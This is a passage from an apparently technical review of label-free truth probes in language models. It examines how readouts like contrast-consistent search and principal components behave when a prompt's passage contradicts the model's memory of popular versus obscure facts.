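In most conflict experiments the memory answer is also the true one, so choosing the more accurate end of a direction means choosing the end that agrees with memory more often. A direction that follows the passage on 80% of items would be reported as following memory on 80%. Choosing the end separately for popular and obscure facts would be worse, because a readout that followed memory on 90% of popular facts and the passage on 90% of obscure ones would then seem to follow memory on 90% of both. One way to avoid this is to choose the end once, on ordinary questions with no passage, and keep it for the conflict items.

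Burns and colleagues sketch a way to choose which end of the readout means "true" without labels, using joint statements. If two statements fall at opposite ends, exactly one is true, so joining them with "and" gives a false statement. The end where the joint statement falls should be the false end.

This test is harder to interpret when the prompt conflicts with the model's memory. Suppose the prompt contains both false sentences, about France and about Palau, and the statements are "The capital of Palau is Ngerulmud" and "The capital of France is Rome". These fall at opposite ends whether the readout follows memory or the passage. The joint statement is false under both sources, because the Rome statement is false according to memory and the Ngerulmud statement is false according to the passage. It should fall at the same end as the Rome statement if the direction mainly tracks memory,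 and at the same end as the Ngerulmud statement if it mainly tracks the passage. If the model represents joint statements along the same direction, the test would show which source the direction follows, but not whether that source is right.

Internal coherence maximization is less exposed to the problem because its labels are meaningful words. If a model has learned that cats are mammals, it will tend to assign "True" a higher probability than "False" for that claim. When Wen and colleagues started the search with only wrong labels, accuracy on TruthfulQA fell only moderately. The rule that two different answers can't both be true also helps when a question has several wrong answers, since reversing the labels would mark all of them true. The rule doesn't help choose between just two answers, such as Ngerulmud and Apia, because marking either one true and the other false satisfies it.

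### Other features that satisfy the loss

Farquhar and colleagues proved that the loss leaves open more than the choice between two ends, because scores unrelated to truth can also bring it to zero. Their first theorem applies to any yes-no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of words. If a question has the property, its "Yes" text gets a score of 1 and its "No" text gets a score of 0. If it doesn't, the scores are reversed. The two scores always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so the loss is zero for every pair.

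Their second theorem shows that any probe can be changed to give any chosen set of answers without changing its corrected loss on any pair. The change replaces both of the probe's scores *p* with 1 − *p* wherever it disagrees with the chosen answers. Those answers could follow memory for popular facts and the passage for obscure ones, so the loss by itself doesn't rule out a popularity split.

The theorems show that such probes exist among all possible functions. But as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge, a linear probe can't compute most of these functions from the activations, and training might not find the ones it can. For example, the number of words in a question is probably hard to read from a single direction. Still, the theorems show that consistency can't explain why the method finds truth when it does, so the explanation has to come from which features are salient in the activations.

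Some evidence suggests that truth is often salient. Burns and colleagues trained probes on one task and tested them on others. A probe trained on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy across the tasks, and a feature specific to product reviews wouldn't transfer that well. But they did not deliberately include a strong competing feature in their datasets.

### Random words and Alice's opinion

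Farquhar and colleagues added such rivals, mainly using film reviews and the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla. The task was to say whether a review was positive or negative. In one experiment they added "Banana" to the end of half the prompts and "Shed" to the other half. The accuracy of the label-free methods fell to 50%, which is chance. The principal component separated the prompts by the added word instead, and so did many of the 50 runs of contrast-consistent search, which differed only in their random starting point.

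In a more realistic version, the prompt described Alice, an expert on film reviews, and gave her randomly assigned opinion of whether the review was positive or negative. The methods recovered Alice's opinion accurately and the review's actual sentiment poorly. A version of T5 fine-tuned to follow instructions showed an equally clear effect only when Alice repeated her opinion several times.

Farquhar and colleagues note that the probes could simply detect whether the word "positive" or "negative" at the end matches the one Alice used, rather than represent anybody's opinion. Similarly, a readout on the Palau prompt could respond to whether the name in the question has already appeared, without representing what the passage claims.

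A third experiment is closer to a popularity split. The task was to name the topic of a text, and half of the texts were about companies. In the worked examples at the start of the prompt, Alice answered correctly except when the topic was a company, because she disliked capitalism. Farquhar and colleagues used only the other topics to decide which end of each direction meant "true", so a direction could give either the right answer or Alice's answer for companies. Almost half of the contrast-consistent search probes gave Alice's wrong answer for companies but were accurate on the other topics. The principal component mostly gave the right answer for companies and other topics.

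A single direction, with its "true" end fixed in advance, therefore followed the truth on one class of items and someone else's answers on another. But this division came from the prompt, not from how well the model knew the facts. The effect may also not be general, because Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce it in three other models. They did reproduce, in weaker form, the experiment with Alice's explicit opinion. In Mistral 7B, most contrast-consistent search probes fell to chance accuracy on the sentiment, but only a few learned Alice's opinion instead.

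### Professors, politics and toxicity

In February 2026, Canavan and colleagues tested a wider range of methods on Llama 3.1, mostly the 8-billion-parameter version. They gave the model a maths problem from GSM8K with one right and one wrong solution, and asked which was more correct. They then added one of three cues to a solution chosen at random: a professor's agreement, extra punctuation, or the past or future tense.

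The professor's opinion lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Punctuation changed accuracy by less than 5 points for most methods, and tense by less than 2. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's opinion is the most salient of the three cues.

Two other datasets already had competing features. LIAR contains political statements labeled for both accuracy and political leaning. When the prompt asked about political leaning, every method's answers matched that label better than the accuracy label. Nearly every method's answers still did when the prompt asked about accuracy, and the only exceptions were combinations of many principal components. Civil Comments contains comments from news sites. The prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, but most methods' answers matched the toxicity labels at least as well as the labels for sexually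 explicit content.

These results fit the idea that label-free methods find the most salient feature, but they don't fully test it. Canavan and colleagues infer which feature is more salient from which one the methods find, so almost any result would fit. Measuring the variance along each feature's direction beforehand would let researchers predict which feature the methods will find and then check the prediction. A small model may also be unable to judge many of the statements in LIAR, in which case it would have no knowledge of their truth for a readout to find.

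Of these cues, the professor's opinion is the most similar to a contradicting passage, but it is right half the time, so truth and the professor's opinion are separate features and a method can find either one. When every passage is false, agreement with memory and agreement with the passage divide the items in the same way and differ only in which end is taken as true.

Canavan and colleagues also tested whether scores can show that a question has no answer the model could know. They gave the 70-billion-parameter model a mix of maths solutions and political opinions. Every label-free method scored the opinions about as extremely as the maths. A high truth score for a proposed capital of Palau would thus be weak evidence that the model had ever learned the capital.

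### Cluster normalisation, ensembles and easy labels

Laurito and colleagues propose a remedy based on their explanation of the "Banana" result. They suggest that the word doesn't cancel out, even though it appears in both texts of a pair, because it changes how the model represents the words around it. Suppose the "positive" and "negative" texts of a pair differ by 6 along some line when the prompt ends in "Banana", and by 2 when it ends in "Shed". Subtracting the overall averages removes 4 from every difference, leaving 2 for "Banana" and −2 for "Shed", so the line now separates the two words perfectly.

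Their remedy, cluster normalisation, groups pairs with similar activations, then subtracts the averages within each group. In the example, it would subtract 6 from the "Banana" pairs and 2 from the "Shed" pairs, removing the distraction completely. It groups the pairs by the average of their two texts' activations, which should hide the difference between true and false. The table gives the accuracy on film reviews in Mistral 7B.

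| Distraction and method | Ordinary averages | Averages within groups |
|---|---|---|
| Random words, contrast-consistent search | 53% | 77% |
| Random words, principal component | 51% | 81% |
| Alice's opinion, contrast-consistent search | 56% | 77% |
| Alice's opinion, principal component | 68% | 69% |

Three of the four results improve a lot, but a probe trained on labels still does better, scoring 94% with the random words and 85% with Alice. Canavan and colleagues found that cluster normalisation made no appreciable difference on the maths problems with a professor's opinion.

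The method could also fail on conflicts if it sorted the pairs perfectly, with questions about the passage answer in one group and questions about the memory answer in the other. Within the first group, every "Yes" would agree with the passage and contradict memory. Subtracting the group's average would remove both agreement with the passage and agreement with memory, leaving nothing for the readout to find.

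Another remedy is to combine many directions. Canavan and colleagues added up the scores of up to 256 principal components or random directions, reversing the sign of each new direction unless it agreed with the running total on most examples. This makes the directions consistent with one another, but the ensemble as a whole can still have the wrong sign. Ensembles of principal components did well on the accuracy question in LIAR, but no ensemble was reliable across all the tests.

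A third option is to train on labels for easy questions. Canavan and colleagues trained a probe on statements about which of two numbers is larger, then tested it on the harder tasks. They also combined this training with the contrast-consistent search loss, and used the easy statements to weight the directions in an ensemble. The combinations reduced some of the errors but didn't remove them reliably.

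The simple version did best in one case, telling safe sequences of computer commands from malicious ones when at least 99% of the unlabelled training examples were safe. The probe trained on numbers reached an AUROC of 0.87 with the larger Llama model, where no other method got above 0.75, but only 0.67 with the smaller model.

Labels for easy questions also establish which end of a direction means "true", at least on those questions. But statements about numbers are common knowledge and come with no passage, so they can't show how the direction will behave when a prompt contradicts a fact the model barely knows. Labelled examples of such conflicts could show that, but someone would first have to decide whether the model's memory or the passage counts as right.

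## Three ways popularity could split a readout

There is no direct test of a popularity split, so the case for expecting one depends on how it might arise. The model might resolve the conflict between memory and passage internally, in which case the readout would reflect the outcome. The readout's direction might instead mix agreement with memory and agreement with the passage. Or the readout might follow memory alone and lose the signal on obscure facts, which would look like a split even though the readout never followed the passage.

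### A single verdict

Suppose the model weighs its memory against the passage to reach one internal judgement, and the readout measures this judgement. In the Bayesian example with a 9-to-1 passage, the log odds on the memory answer were 2.40 for France and −1.35 for Palau. If *D*, the truth score of the memory answer minus that of the passage answer, rises and falls with these log odds, it is positive for France and negative for Palau. The readout then splits by popularity even though it correctly measures what the model concluded after reading the passage.

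On this account, a readout splits only in models and prompts where the verdict depends on popularity. Fouilhé and colleagues found that the frequency effect vanished in Qwen3 14B and 32B, so a readout of the verdict should not split by popularity in those models, at least with the same prompts. The assistants that adopted almost every false sentence when they saw the passage alone would give a negative *D* for popular facts too.

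But the verdict can differ from the answer the model is about to give. If a prompt tells the model to answer only from the document, the model will say "Rome", but the instruction is no evidence that Rome is the capital of France, so the model's judgement about the truth should still be Paris. A readout that changed with the instruction would be tracking the upcoming answer rather than the verdict.

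### A direction that mixes memory and passage

The model may also keep the two sources separate, and the readout may combine them. A small calculation with arbitrary numbers illustrates how this could produce a split, but it is not a finding about any model.

Take the difference *d* between the adjusted "Yes" and "No" activations of a contrast pair, and suppose that

*d* = *s* · *m* · *u* + *k* · *c* · *v*.

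In this formula, *m* is +1 if memory supports "yes" and −1 if it supports "no", and *c* is defined the same way for the passage. The directions *u* and *v* are perpendicular and have length 1. The strength of the memory signal, *s*, is 3 for popular facts and 0.2 for obscure ones, with equal numbers of each. The strength of the passage signal, *k*, is 1 for both, because a model can read "Apia" in a passage as easily as "Rome".

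Memory and passage agree in 90% of the pairs used for fitting, as they might in a collection of mostly accurate documents. Each source supports "yes" half the time. The first principal component then depends on three averages. The average square of the memory signal is (9 + 0.04) / 2 = 4.52, that of the passage signal is 1, and the average product of the two is 1.6 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 1.28. The angle θ between the component and *u* satisfies

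tan 2θ = 2 × 1.28 / (4.52 − 1) = 0.73,

so θ is about 18 degrees. The readout's score for a pair is

*s* · *m* · cos θ + *k* · *c* · sin θ = 0.95 *s* · *m* + 0.31 *c*.

When memory supports "yes" and the passage supports "no", the score is about +2.5 for a popular fact (France) and −0.12 for an obscure one (Palau), so the same direction follows memory in the first case and the passage in the second.

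The component leans towards *v* because the two signals usually agree, so a direction that includes some of both varies more than *u* alone. The lean doesn't matter for France, but Palau's memory signal is so weak that even a small share of the passage signal outweighs it. This happens when *s* falls below *k* tan θ, or about 0.32.

A researcher who looked only at the fitting data might not notice that the readout disagrees with memory on obscure conflicts, because these make up only 5% of the pairs. The readout agrees with memory on the other 95%.

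The proportion of conflicts in the fitting data determines whether the split appears. The table gives the scores on conflicts with *m* = +1. A negative angle means the component leans away from the passage.

| Fitting pairs in which memory and passage agree | Angle from *u* | Popular conflict | Obscure conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 18° | +2.54 | −0.12 |
| 50% | 0° | +3.00 | +0.20 |
| None | −21° | +3.16 | +0.55 |

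With an even mix, the average product is zero, the component lies exactly along *u*, and the readout follows memory for both kinds of fact. With only conflicts, it also follows memory for both, if the researcher picks the end that favours memory. But it does so partly by raising an answer's score when the passage contradicts it, so it would reject an obscure answer that both sources support, with a score of −0.17. A test containing only conflicts would miss this failure.

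With these strengths, the split occurs only if at least 73% of the fitting pairs are agreements. Raising *s* for obscure facts from 0.2 to 0.5 removes the split at every level of agreement. If popular facts made up less than about 11% of an even mix of agreements and conflicts, the passage signal would vary more than the memory signal, so the component would lie along *v* and follow the passage even for France. Nobody has measured *s* and *k* for popular and obscure facts in a real model, so the calculation shows only that a linear readout can split and under which conditions.

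### The same numbers under contrast-consistent search

Contrast-consistent search can behave differently on these data. If the two texts of a pair lie at +*d*/2 and −*d*/2 and the probe has no constant term, its two scores add up to 1 whatever its direction. The consistency term is then always zero, and the loss reduces to the confidence term.

Popular facts can dominate the principal component because it depends on squared distances. Once the probe scores a pair near 0 or 1, pushing the score further barely lowers the confidence term. Popular pairs reach that point early, so the remaining loss comes mostly from obscure pairs, where the passage signal is stronger. The size of this effect depends on the length of the probe's weight vector *w*, because a longer vector pushes scores closer to 0 and 1. The table gives the direction with the lowest loss when 90% of pairs agree, and the positions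 of conflict pairs along it.

| Length of *w* | Angle from *u* | Popular conflict | Obscure conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 30° | +2.11 | −0.32 |
| 2 | 55° | +0.90 | −0.70 |
| 6 | 86° | −0.79 | −0.98 |

The split is wider with short weights than with the principal component, but it disappears with long weights because the probe then follows the passage for popular facts too.

An even mix of agreements and conflicts can now also produce a split. When *w* has length 2, two directions tie for the lowest loss, one about 46 degrees to each side of *u*. The one leaning towards the passage splits on conflicts, while the other follows memory on conflicts but rejects obscure answers that both sources support. Conflicts alone still give no split, because some directions put every memory answer clearly on the same side.

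In practice, contrast-consistent search may not find the best direction. Without noise, nearly every direction brings the loss close to zero if the weight vector is long enough, so the result could depend more on the random starting point and when training stops. Real activations also have thousands of dimensions, many of which carry other features that give a low loss. The calculation therefore gives a firmer prediction for the principal component than for contrast-consistent search.

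### Do memory and passage have directions of their own?

The calculation assumes that a model represents agreement with memory and agreement with the passage separately. They are at least different properties, since a model that follows a false context is well grounded in that context but factually wrong, as *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) points out.

The closest published model is in *Multi-Step Knowledge Interaction Analysis via Rank-2 Subspace Disentanglement* (Islam, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2025). Earlier work had treated the choice between memory and context as movement along one direction. Islam and colleagues found that one direction was not enough in versions of Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Mistral with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Different kinds of interaction, such as a passage contradicting memory and a passage supporting it, overlapped along a single direction, whereas two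 directions accounted for nearly all the variation.

They also argue that one projection can't recover the strengths of both sources. In the illustration, a score of 0.5 could come from an obscure fact that memory and the passage both support, or from a better-known fact (*s* = 0.85) that memory supports but the passage contradicts.

Islam and colleagues tested whether their two directions affect behaviour by setting the activations along them by hand and comparing the model's answers with those it gave when instructed to use memory, context or both. The answers matched in 83% to 96% of cases, which is fairly good evidence that the directions influence which source the model uses. It is weaker evidence about truth readouts, because the method learned the directions from instructions about which source to follow. The method also forced the directions to be perpendicular, so the right angle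 in the illustration remains an assumption. If *u* and *v* overlapped, even a readout exactly along *u* would pick up some of the passage signal, and it could split no matter how the researcher chose the fitting data.

The failure of a single direction is not strong evidence against a single verdict, either. The direction in the earlier work was designed for conflicts, and much of its failure is on other interactions. A model could also hold separate signals in its middle layers and combine them into a verdict later.

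*Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) provides some evidence on memory alone. It used an unsupervised method to divide the activations of Qwen2.5 1.5B into parts, two of which carried knowledge the model had retrieved about an entity. So retrieved facts may occupy an identifiable part of the activations. But a part that holds a retrieved answer such as "Ngerulmud" doesn't necessarily record whether a claim in the prompt agrees with it.

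Adding a passage might also change the memory direction itself. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) compares the vector from false to true statements with and without context, and reports that it is generally longer with context. The extra length could come from an added passage signal, but it could equally mean that context strengthens a single judgement.

Labelled probes have already been shown to work on one class of statements and reverse on another. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) describes probes trained on simple affirmative statements, which separated true from false almost perfectly from layer 4 onward. On negated versions of the same statements, probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0, so they ranked nearly every false statement above the true ones. Probes from the middle layers did not have this problem. One explanation is that the early probes relied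 on a feature that coincides with truth in affirmative statements and opposes it in negated ones. A readout that mixes memory with the passage would fail similarly on conflicts about obscure facts, but only where the memory signal was too weak to compensate.

### A memory signal that fades

A readout could instead track memory and ignore the passage. Its score for a pair is *s* · *m* plus noise. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the readout picks the memory answer on 99.9% of popular conflicts (*s* = 3) and 58% of obscure ones (*s* = 0.2). On the other 42% of obscure conflicts, the readout appears to follow the passage, but it would pick the non-memory answer just as often if the passage were missing.

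As the memory signal weakens, the rate at which the readout chooses the memory answer approaches 50%, but there is no reason to expect it to fall below that. In a real split, the readout would choose the passage answer more than half the time on obscure facts.

The two explanations can be hard to tell apart. With the same amount of noise, the mixed direction in the first calculation would pick the memory answer on about 45% of obscure conflicts. With 100 such conflicts, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so the result could look like chance under either explanation.

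### How a truth direction could come from memory

In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) explain in detail why the strength of a memory might affect a truth signal. They first argue that a model would represent truth because false statements tend to appear together. In a collection of news articles where annotators had judged whether each event happened, two events from the same article were both definitely false about twice as often as expected by chance. A model that recognises one false statement can therefore better predict the next statement.

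To isolate this effect, they built artificial data from four-token sequences: a subject, its answer, another subject and its answer. "France Paris Palau Ngerulmud" would be a true sequence. With probability ρ both answers are right, and otherwise both are random. Knowing whether the first answer is right helps a model predict the second. With many possible answers, the benefit per sequence is the binary entropy of ρ, which is 1 bit if half the sequences are true and 0.08 bits if 99% are.

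They then analysed a one-layer network. After training, the subject and the answer make nearly opposite contributions to the activations. "France" adds a "Paris" component of size β and subtracts a "France" component of size α, while "Paris" adds "France" and subtracts "Paris". These contributions cancel in a true statement but not in "France Rome", so the false statement leaves a longer activation vector, whose length in effect reflects whether the stated answer matches the stored one.

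A linear probe can't read the length of a vector directly, and Ravfogel and colleagues prove that no direction separates true from false at this stage. The next step, layer normalisation, rescales every vector to the same length. The activations also include a constant component that marks the token's position in the sequence. After rescaling, this component is larger when the original vector was shorter, which is when the statement was true. Truth is now visible along a single direction. The margin, half the distance between true and false statements on that direction, is

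δ = [1 / (2√2)] × [1 − 1 / √(1 + α² + β²)].

The margin is about 0.149 when α and β are both 1, and about 0.013 when both are 0.2, so a fivefold drop in the strength of the stored associations reduces the margin by a factor of about 11. For small values, the margin shrinks with the square of the strength, so a truth signal could weaken faster than the stored associations it depends on.

The proof seems to omit a factor of 1/2. The network averages the contributions of two tokens, which should halve them, but the proof calculates lengths from the full amounts. Restoring the factor replaces α² + β² with (α² + β²)/4 and gives margins of about 0.065 and 0.0035. True and false statements still separate, and the contrast between strong and weak associations becomes larger.

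Applying this to popularity is an extrapolation. The analysis assumes that all facts share the same α and β and that every subject is equally common, so the theory does not cover a network that stores some facts more strongly than others. Suppose anyway that the coefficients were 1 for France and 0.2 for Palau. The published formula would then place a true statement about either country at 0.71, "France Rome" at 0.41 and "Palau Apia" at 0.68. *D* would be 0.30 for France and 0.03 for Palau. Because both values are positive, the mechanism predicts that the memory signal weakens for less popular facts but does not predict a popularity split.

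It also predicts that a readout that scores single statements against a fixed threshold will classify false statements as true when the model's memory of the fact is weak, because the model has little information that conflicts with them. For example, a threshold halfway between the scores of the two France statements would be 0.56, and the readout would then classify both "Palau Ngerulmud" and "Palau Apia" as true. Contrast pairs partly avoid this problem by comparing the two answers with each other.

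In this artificial world, the true answer is defined as the one that appears most often with the subject in training, so the direction would follow memory even when memory is outdated.

### False sentences before a question

The network also uses the truth signal, becoming more confident in its stored answer to the second statement when the first is true and less confident when it is false. Ravfogel and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in Llama 3 8B, using sentences about which language a person speaks. The model completed such a sentence after reading several others that were all true or all false. The correct answer was about 4.5 times less likely after two false sentences than after two true ones.

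They then tried to undo the effect. A linear classifier could separate true from false statements with over 95% accuracy in the middle and late layers, so the researchers took the average difference between the two classes at layer 11, multiplied it by 3 and added it to the activations. This tended to make the correct answer more likely, even after false sentences, so the direction influences the model's output as well as being detectable by a probe. However, the experiment covered only one relation, and the preceding sentences did not directly contradict the answer.

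The result makes it harder to interpret the readout as simply following memory. If false text moves the activations for everything that follows towards the "false" end, a passage could lower confidence in the memory answer, Ngerulmud, without making Apia or any other rival look true.

The evidence for the mechanism itself is weaker. Ravfogel and colleagues followed Pythia 6.9B through training, measuring how often it recalled the right word and how well a probe classified the surrounding statements as true or false.

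| Training step | Correct recall | AUROC of the probe |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 24% | 0.59 |
| 20,000 | 66% | 0.75 |
| 80,000 | 82% | 0.80 |
| 143,000 | 88% | 0.83 |

Both rise together, whereas in the artificial data the network memorised nearly everything before a truth direction appeared. The probe figures are also rough, since the untrained network scored 0.38 where chance is 0.5. In Pythia the truth signal built up gradually over many layers, with no sign that layer normalisation created it. Large models may still compare stored and stated answers, but they seem to do it differently.

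### Does frequent exposure improve linear encoding?

Any such comparison requires the model to retrieve the stored answer in a usable form. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, tested whether that form becomes more linear as facts become more frequent. For each of 25 relations, such as a country's capital, they approximated the model's computation with a single formula,

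*o* ≈ *W* · *x* + *b*,

where *x* is the activation at the subject's name in a middle layer, *o* is the final activation that produces the answer, and *W* and *b* are the same for every subject in the relation. To test the formula, they used it to edit the subject's activation so that the model would give a different subject's answer, and recorded how often this worked. They call that share causality.

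Causality correlated at 0.82 with the average number of times that subjects and answers appeared together in OLMo's training text. The correlation was 0.66 for subject frequency and 0.59 for answer frequency. The pair count was the best predictor, as it was for accuracy and confidence. Causality was consistently above 0.9 once the average pair had appeared about 1,000 times for OLMo 7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J and 4,000 times for OLMo 1B. These thresholds held at different points in training, so the number of exposures seems to matter more than when they occurred.

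The example of stars and their constellations shows that a model can know facts without encoding them linearly. The average pair appeared only 21 times. OLMo 7B answered 84% of questions about these pairs correctly after a few examples, but its causality was 44%. A readout that depends on linear structure could therefore miss facts that the model can state, as a fading signal would require.

This correlation is across relations, so it doesn't show that France has a clearer representation than Palau. It might even suggest the opposite, because a good formula works for nearly every subject in its relation. If the many frequent countries give the capital relation a clean linear form, Palau may benefit too. Merullo and colleagues also measured how a model gets from a subject to an answer, not whether it separates true statements from false ones.

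Cheang and colleagues compared popular and obscure subjects more directly. They found that wrong answers with little connection to what the model had learned about the subject came with smaller activations at the subject's name. Such answers made up 94% of all answers about the least popular subjects and 34% about the most popular. They also cite earlier work in which frequent entities had larger activations. These findings fit a smaller *s* for obscure facts, although the length of an activation depends on more than the strength of one memory. A filter on closed-book answers would also remove most of these cases, because the answers are wrong.

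*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) examines where the correct answer ranks among all possible next tokens when a model is confidently wrong. For common facts from the TriviaQA dataset, fewer than 8.3% of correct answers ranked below the top 100. For the more obscure facts in PopQA, the share was 19.0% in one model and 34.7% in another. These figures, too, cover only cases where the model failed to recall the answer, so they show how weak a memory can be, not how weak it typically is for facts that pass a filter. The two datasets also differ in ways other than popularity.

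A test on a wider range of facts suggests the signal is often strong in larger models. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) trained labelled probes on short statements from Wikidata, such as which branch of the armed forces a person served in. They sampled subjects from every tenth of the fame distribution so that well-known names would not dominate, and tested on relations absent from the training data. With a million labels, the error (1 minus AUROC) was 0.18 for the smallest Qwen2.5 model (0.5 billion parameters) and 0.056 for the largest (72 billion).

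This result looks slightly better than it is because a classifier can partly guess the answer from spelling in two of the test relations. The average could also hide a large difference between famous and obscure subjects. Suppose the probe ranked well-known facts perfectly and gave unknown ones random scores in the middle of the range. It could then be at chance on a third of all facts, and the overall error would still be 0.056. Wu and Wei drew their sample by fame, so their data could show whether the error rises for obscure subjects, but their results combine all levels of fame.

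## What truth readouts do when the prompt contains other statements

Added text would have different effects on a readout that gives a single verdict, one that mixes memory with the passage, and one whose memory signal fades. Schouten and colleagues measured how readouts respond to added text in Llama 2, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and in OLMo 7B, before and after instruction training. They did not sort their items by popularity.

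In these experiments, the readout scores a hypothesis, which may come after one or more related statements, called premises. Some of the hypotheses come from EntailmentBank, a set of school science questions. One question is about the main function of a tree's trunk. The premises after it include "A trunk is a part of a tree for supporting the tree", marked as correct. The last line proposes the answer "support" and ends with "correct" in one text of the contrast pair and "incorrect" in the other. The premises support the proposed answer when it is right and contradict it when it is wrong.

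If *p*(*h*) is the score of the hypothesis on its own and *p*(*h*; *q*₊) its score after the affirmed premises, the premise effect is

*PE* = *p*(*h*; *q*₊) − *p*(*h*).

A readout that ignored the prompt and followed only memory would have a premise effect of zero.

### Contrast-consistent reflection

The main label-free readout in the study is contrast-consistent reflection, a variant of contrast-consistent search that Schouten and colleagues designed to converge more reliably. Contrast-consistent search with a linear probe asks for the two texts of a pair to lie at equal distances on opposite sides of a plane. The new method asks for more, namely that each text be the mirror image of the other. If *x*₊ and *x*₋ are the adjusted activations of the two texts and *w* is a direction of length 1, the loss is the average over all pairs of

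‖*x*₊ − [*x*₋ − 2(*w* · *x*₋)*w*]‖.

The part in square brackets is the reflection of *x*₋. It reverses the position of *x*₋ along *w* and leaves everything else as it was. Squaring the loss for one pair and multiplying out gives

‖*x*₊ − *x*₋‖² + 4(*w* · *x*₊)(*w* · *x*₋).

Only the second part depends on *w*, and it is lowest when the two texts lie far from zero on opposite sides. When their distances from zero are equal, minimising the squared loss gives exactly the first principal component of the differences. The actual loss isn't squared, so extreme pairs have less influence, but the method should usually find a direction close to that component. As with the principal component, the direction's sign is arbitrary, because replacing *w* with −*w* leaves the loss unchanged.

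### Fitting with and without premises

Schouten and colleagues fitted each readout twice, once on hypotheses alone and once on hypotheses that followed affirmed premises. They tested both versions on new items. The table gives average scores at the layer where each readout was most accurate. "Denied" means the prompt marked the same premises as incorrect.

| Readout and fitting data | Right answer, affirmed | Right answer, denied | Wrong answer, denied | Wrong answer, affirmed |
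|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-free, 7B, no premises | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| Label-free, 7B, with premises | 0.86 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| Label-free, 13B, no premises | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| Label-free, 13B, with premises | 0.85 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.19 |
| Labelled, 7B, no premises | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| Labelled, 7B, with premises | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

In the 7-billion-parameter model, the label-free readout separates right from wrong answers far more widely when it is fitted with premises. This resembles the two-direction calculation, where fitting on pairs in which memory and passage agree pulls the direction towards the passage. But the effect is much smaller in the 13-billion-parameter model, whose readout already gave 0.71 and 0.31 when fitted without premises.

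The readout in the first row was right only 63% of the time, so that row may reflect a poor direction more than a direction for memory. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) reports that, in tests on the same model with nine datasets and 30 random starting points, ordinary contrast-consistent search does not reliably find a good solution. Training with labels may not help much with this model either. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, labelled probes trained on affirmative statements failed to carry over to negated ones on all six topics in Llama 2 7B, but succeeded on all six in Llama 3.1 70B Instruct.

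The gap between right and wrong answers also overstates the effect of the premises. A model may have memorised what a tree's trunk does, so "support" could score higher than a wrong answer even without any premises. The published average for hypotheses alone is about 0.50, but it seems to combine right and wrong answers, which would hide such a difference. In the first row, memory alone could produce the whole gap between 0.55 and 0.45.

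The denied premises help separate the two influences because the question and answer stay the same. Denial lowers the score of a right answer by only 0.03 in the first row but by 0.32 in the second. The readout fitted with premises clearly responds to statements in the prompt, but there is only weak evidence that the other readout does.

### Nonsense and irrelevant premises

Schouten and colleagues also replaced the premises with random letters ("Biy ax pxss mh cqbsx kmasluhk") or with true statements irrelevant to the answer, such as "Role means function" for the tree trunk. Neither should change how likely the answer is. They divided the size of each change in the score by the item's premise effect, so a ratio of 1 means the irrelevant text moved the score as much as the relevant text did.

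When the label-free readout of the 7-billion-parameter model was fitted without premises, the average ratios were 1.04 for random letters and 1.22 for irrelevant statements. One would expect a ratio near 1 if most of the movement came from the presence of extra text. Fitting with premises reduced the ratios to 0.56 and 0.67, which are still large, because a readout that moves half as far for gibberish as for evidence is a poor measure of belief. The labelled probes had similar problems.

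A false sentence about the capital might move a readout's score because it contradicts the model's memory or only because it comes before the question. A weak memory signal would be easier to override in either case, which complicates any comparison between France and Palau.

### Denied premises as a partial conflict

The affirmed premises in the science questions are true, so memory and context support the same answer, and high scores after these premises cannot show which one the readout follows. The denied premises come closer to a conflict between memory and context, because the prompt denies statements the model has probably learned, such as "Fog is made of water droplets".

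After such denials, right answers still scored higher on average than wrong ones in every row of the table. For the label-free readout fitted with premises, the gap fell from 0.68 to 0.08 in the smaller model and from 0.66 to 0.18 in the larger. This gap is an average version of *D*, the truth score of the memory answer minus that of the rival, so it doesn't show how individual items changed. A gap of 0.08 could mean that nearly every item stayed slightly positive, or that some stayed strongly positive while others turned negative.

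Denying a premise is also weaker than asserting a rival answer. If fog were not made of water droplets, something else might still explain why lights are hard to see through it, so a reader who believed the denial might return to the answer's original probability. A reader who believed "The capital of Palau is Apia" would have to reject the correct answer, Ngerulmud. The study therefore cannot show what a readout does when a passage directly contradicts a memorised answer. Its school science facts are also too well known to represent obscure ones.

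No readout did better than chance at any layer while ignoring the premises, so choosing an earlier layer does not isolate memory in these models. Instruction training made the scores in OLMo's later layers depend more on whether the prompt affirmed or denied a premise. Schouten and colleagues suggest that such training makes a model more likely to represent earlier assertions as true, even when they conflict with its own evaluation. That fits Kim and colleagues' finding that OLMo answered from memory less often after instruction training when memory and context directly conflicted.

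### Science facts and unseen pictures

The second dataset, SNLI, contains descriptions of pictures. A premise might describe four children playing in water, and the hypothesis might be that the children are wet. The model has neither the picture nor a memory of it, so the prompt is its only source of information. Comparing these items with the science facts roughly contrasts cases where the model has a relevant memory with cases where it has none.

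When the prompt affirmed the premise, the label-free readout of the 7-billion-parameter model gave nearly the same averages for science facts (0.86 and 0.18) as for picture descriptions (0.82 and 0.19). When the prompt denied the premise, only 5% of the premise effect remained for science facts, compared with 80% for picture descriptions. For example, "The children are wet" would score almost as high after a prompt that called the description incorrect as after one that called it correct.

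It is not clear why. When the model has no memory to draw on, the readout may mostly measure whether the hypothesis fits the words already in the prompt, regardless of what is stated about them. Similarly, the smallest Pythia model in the capitals experiment favoured London even when the prompt stated that the capital was not London. If the same is true of obscure facts as of pictures, a readout on the Palau question might favour Apia just because the name has appeared.

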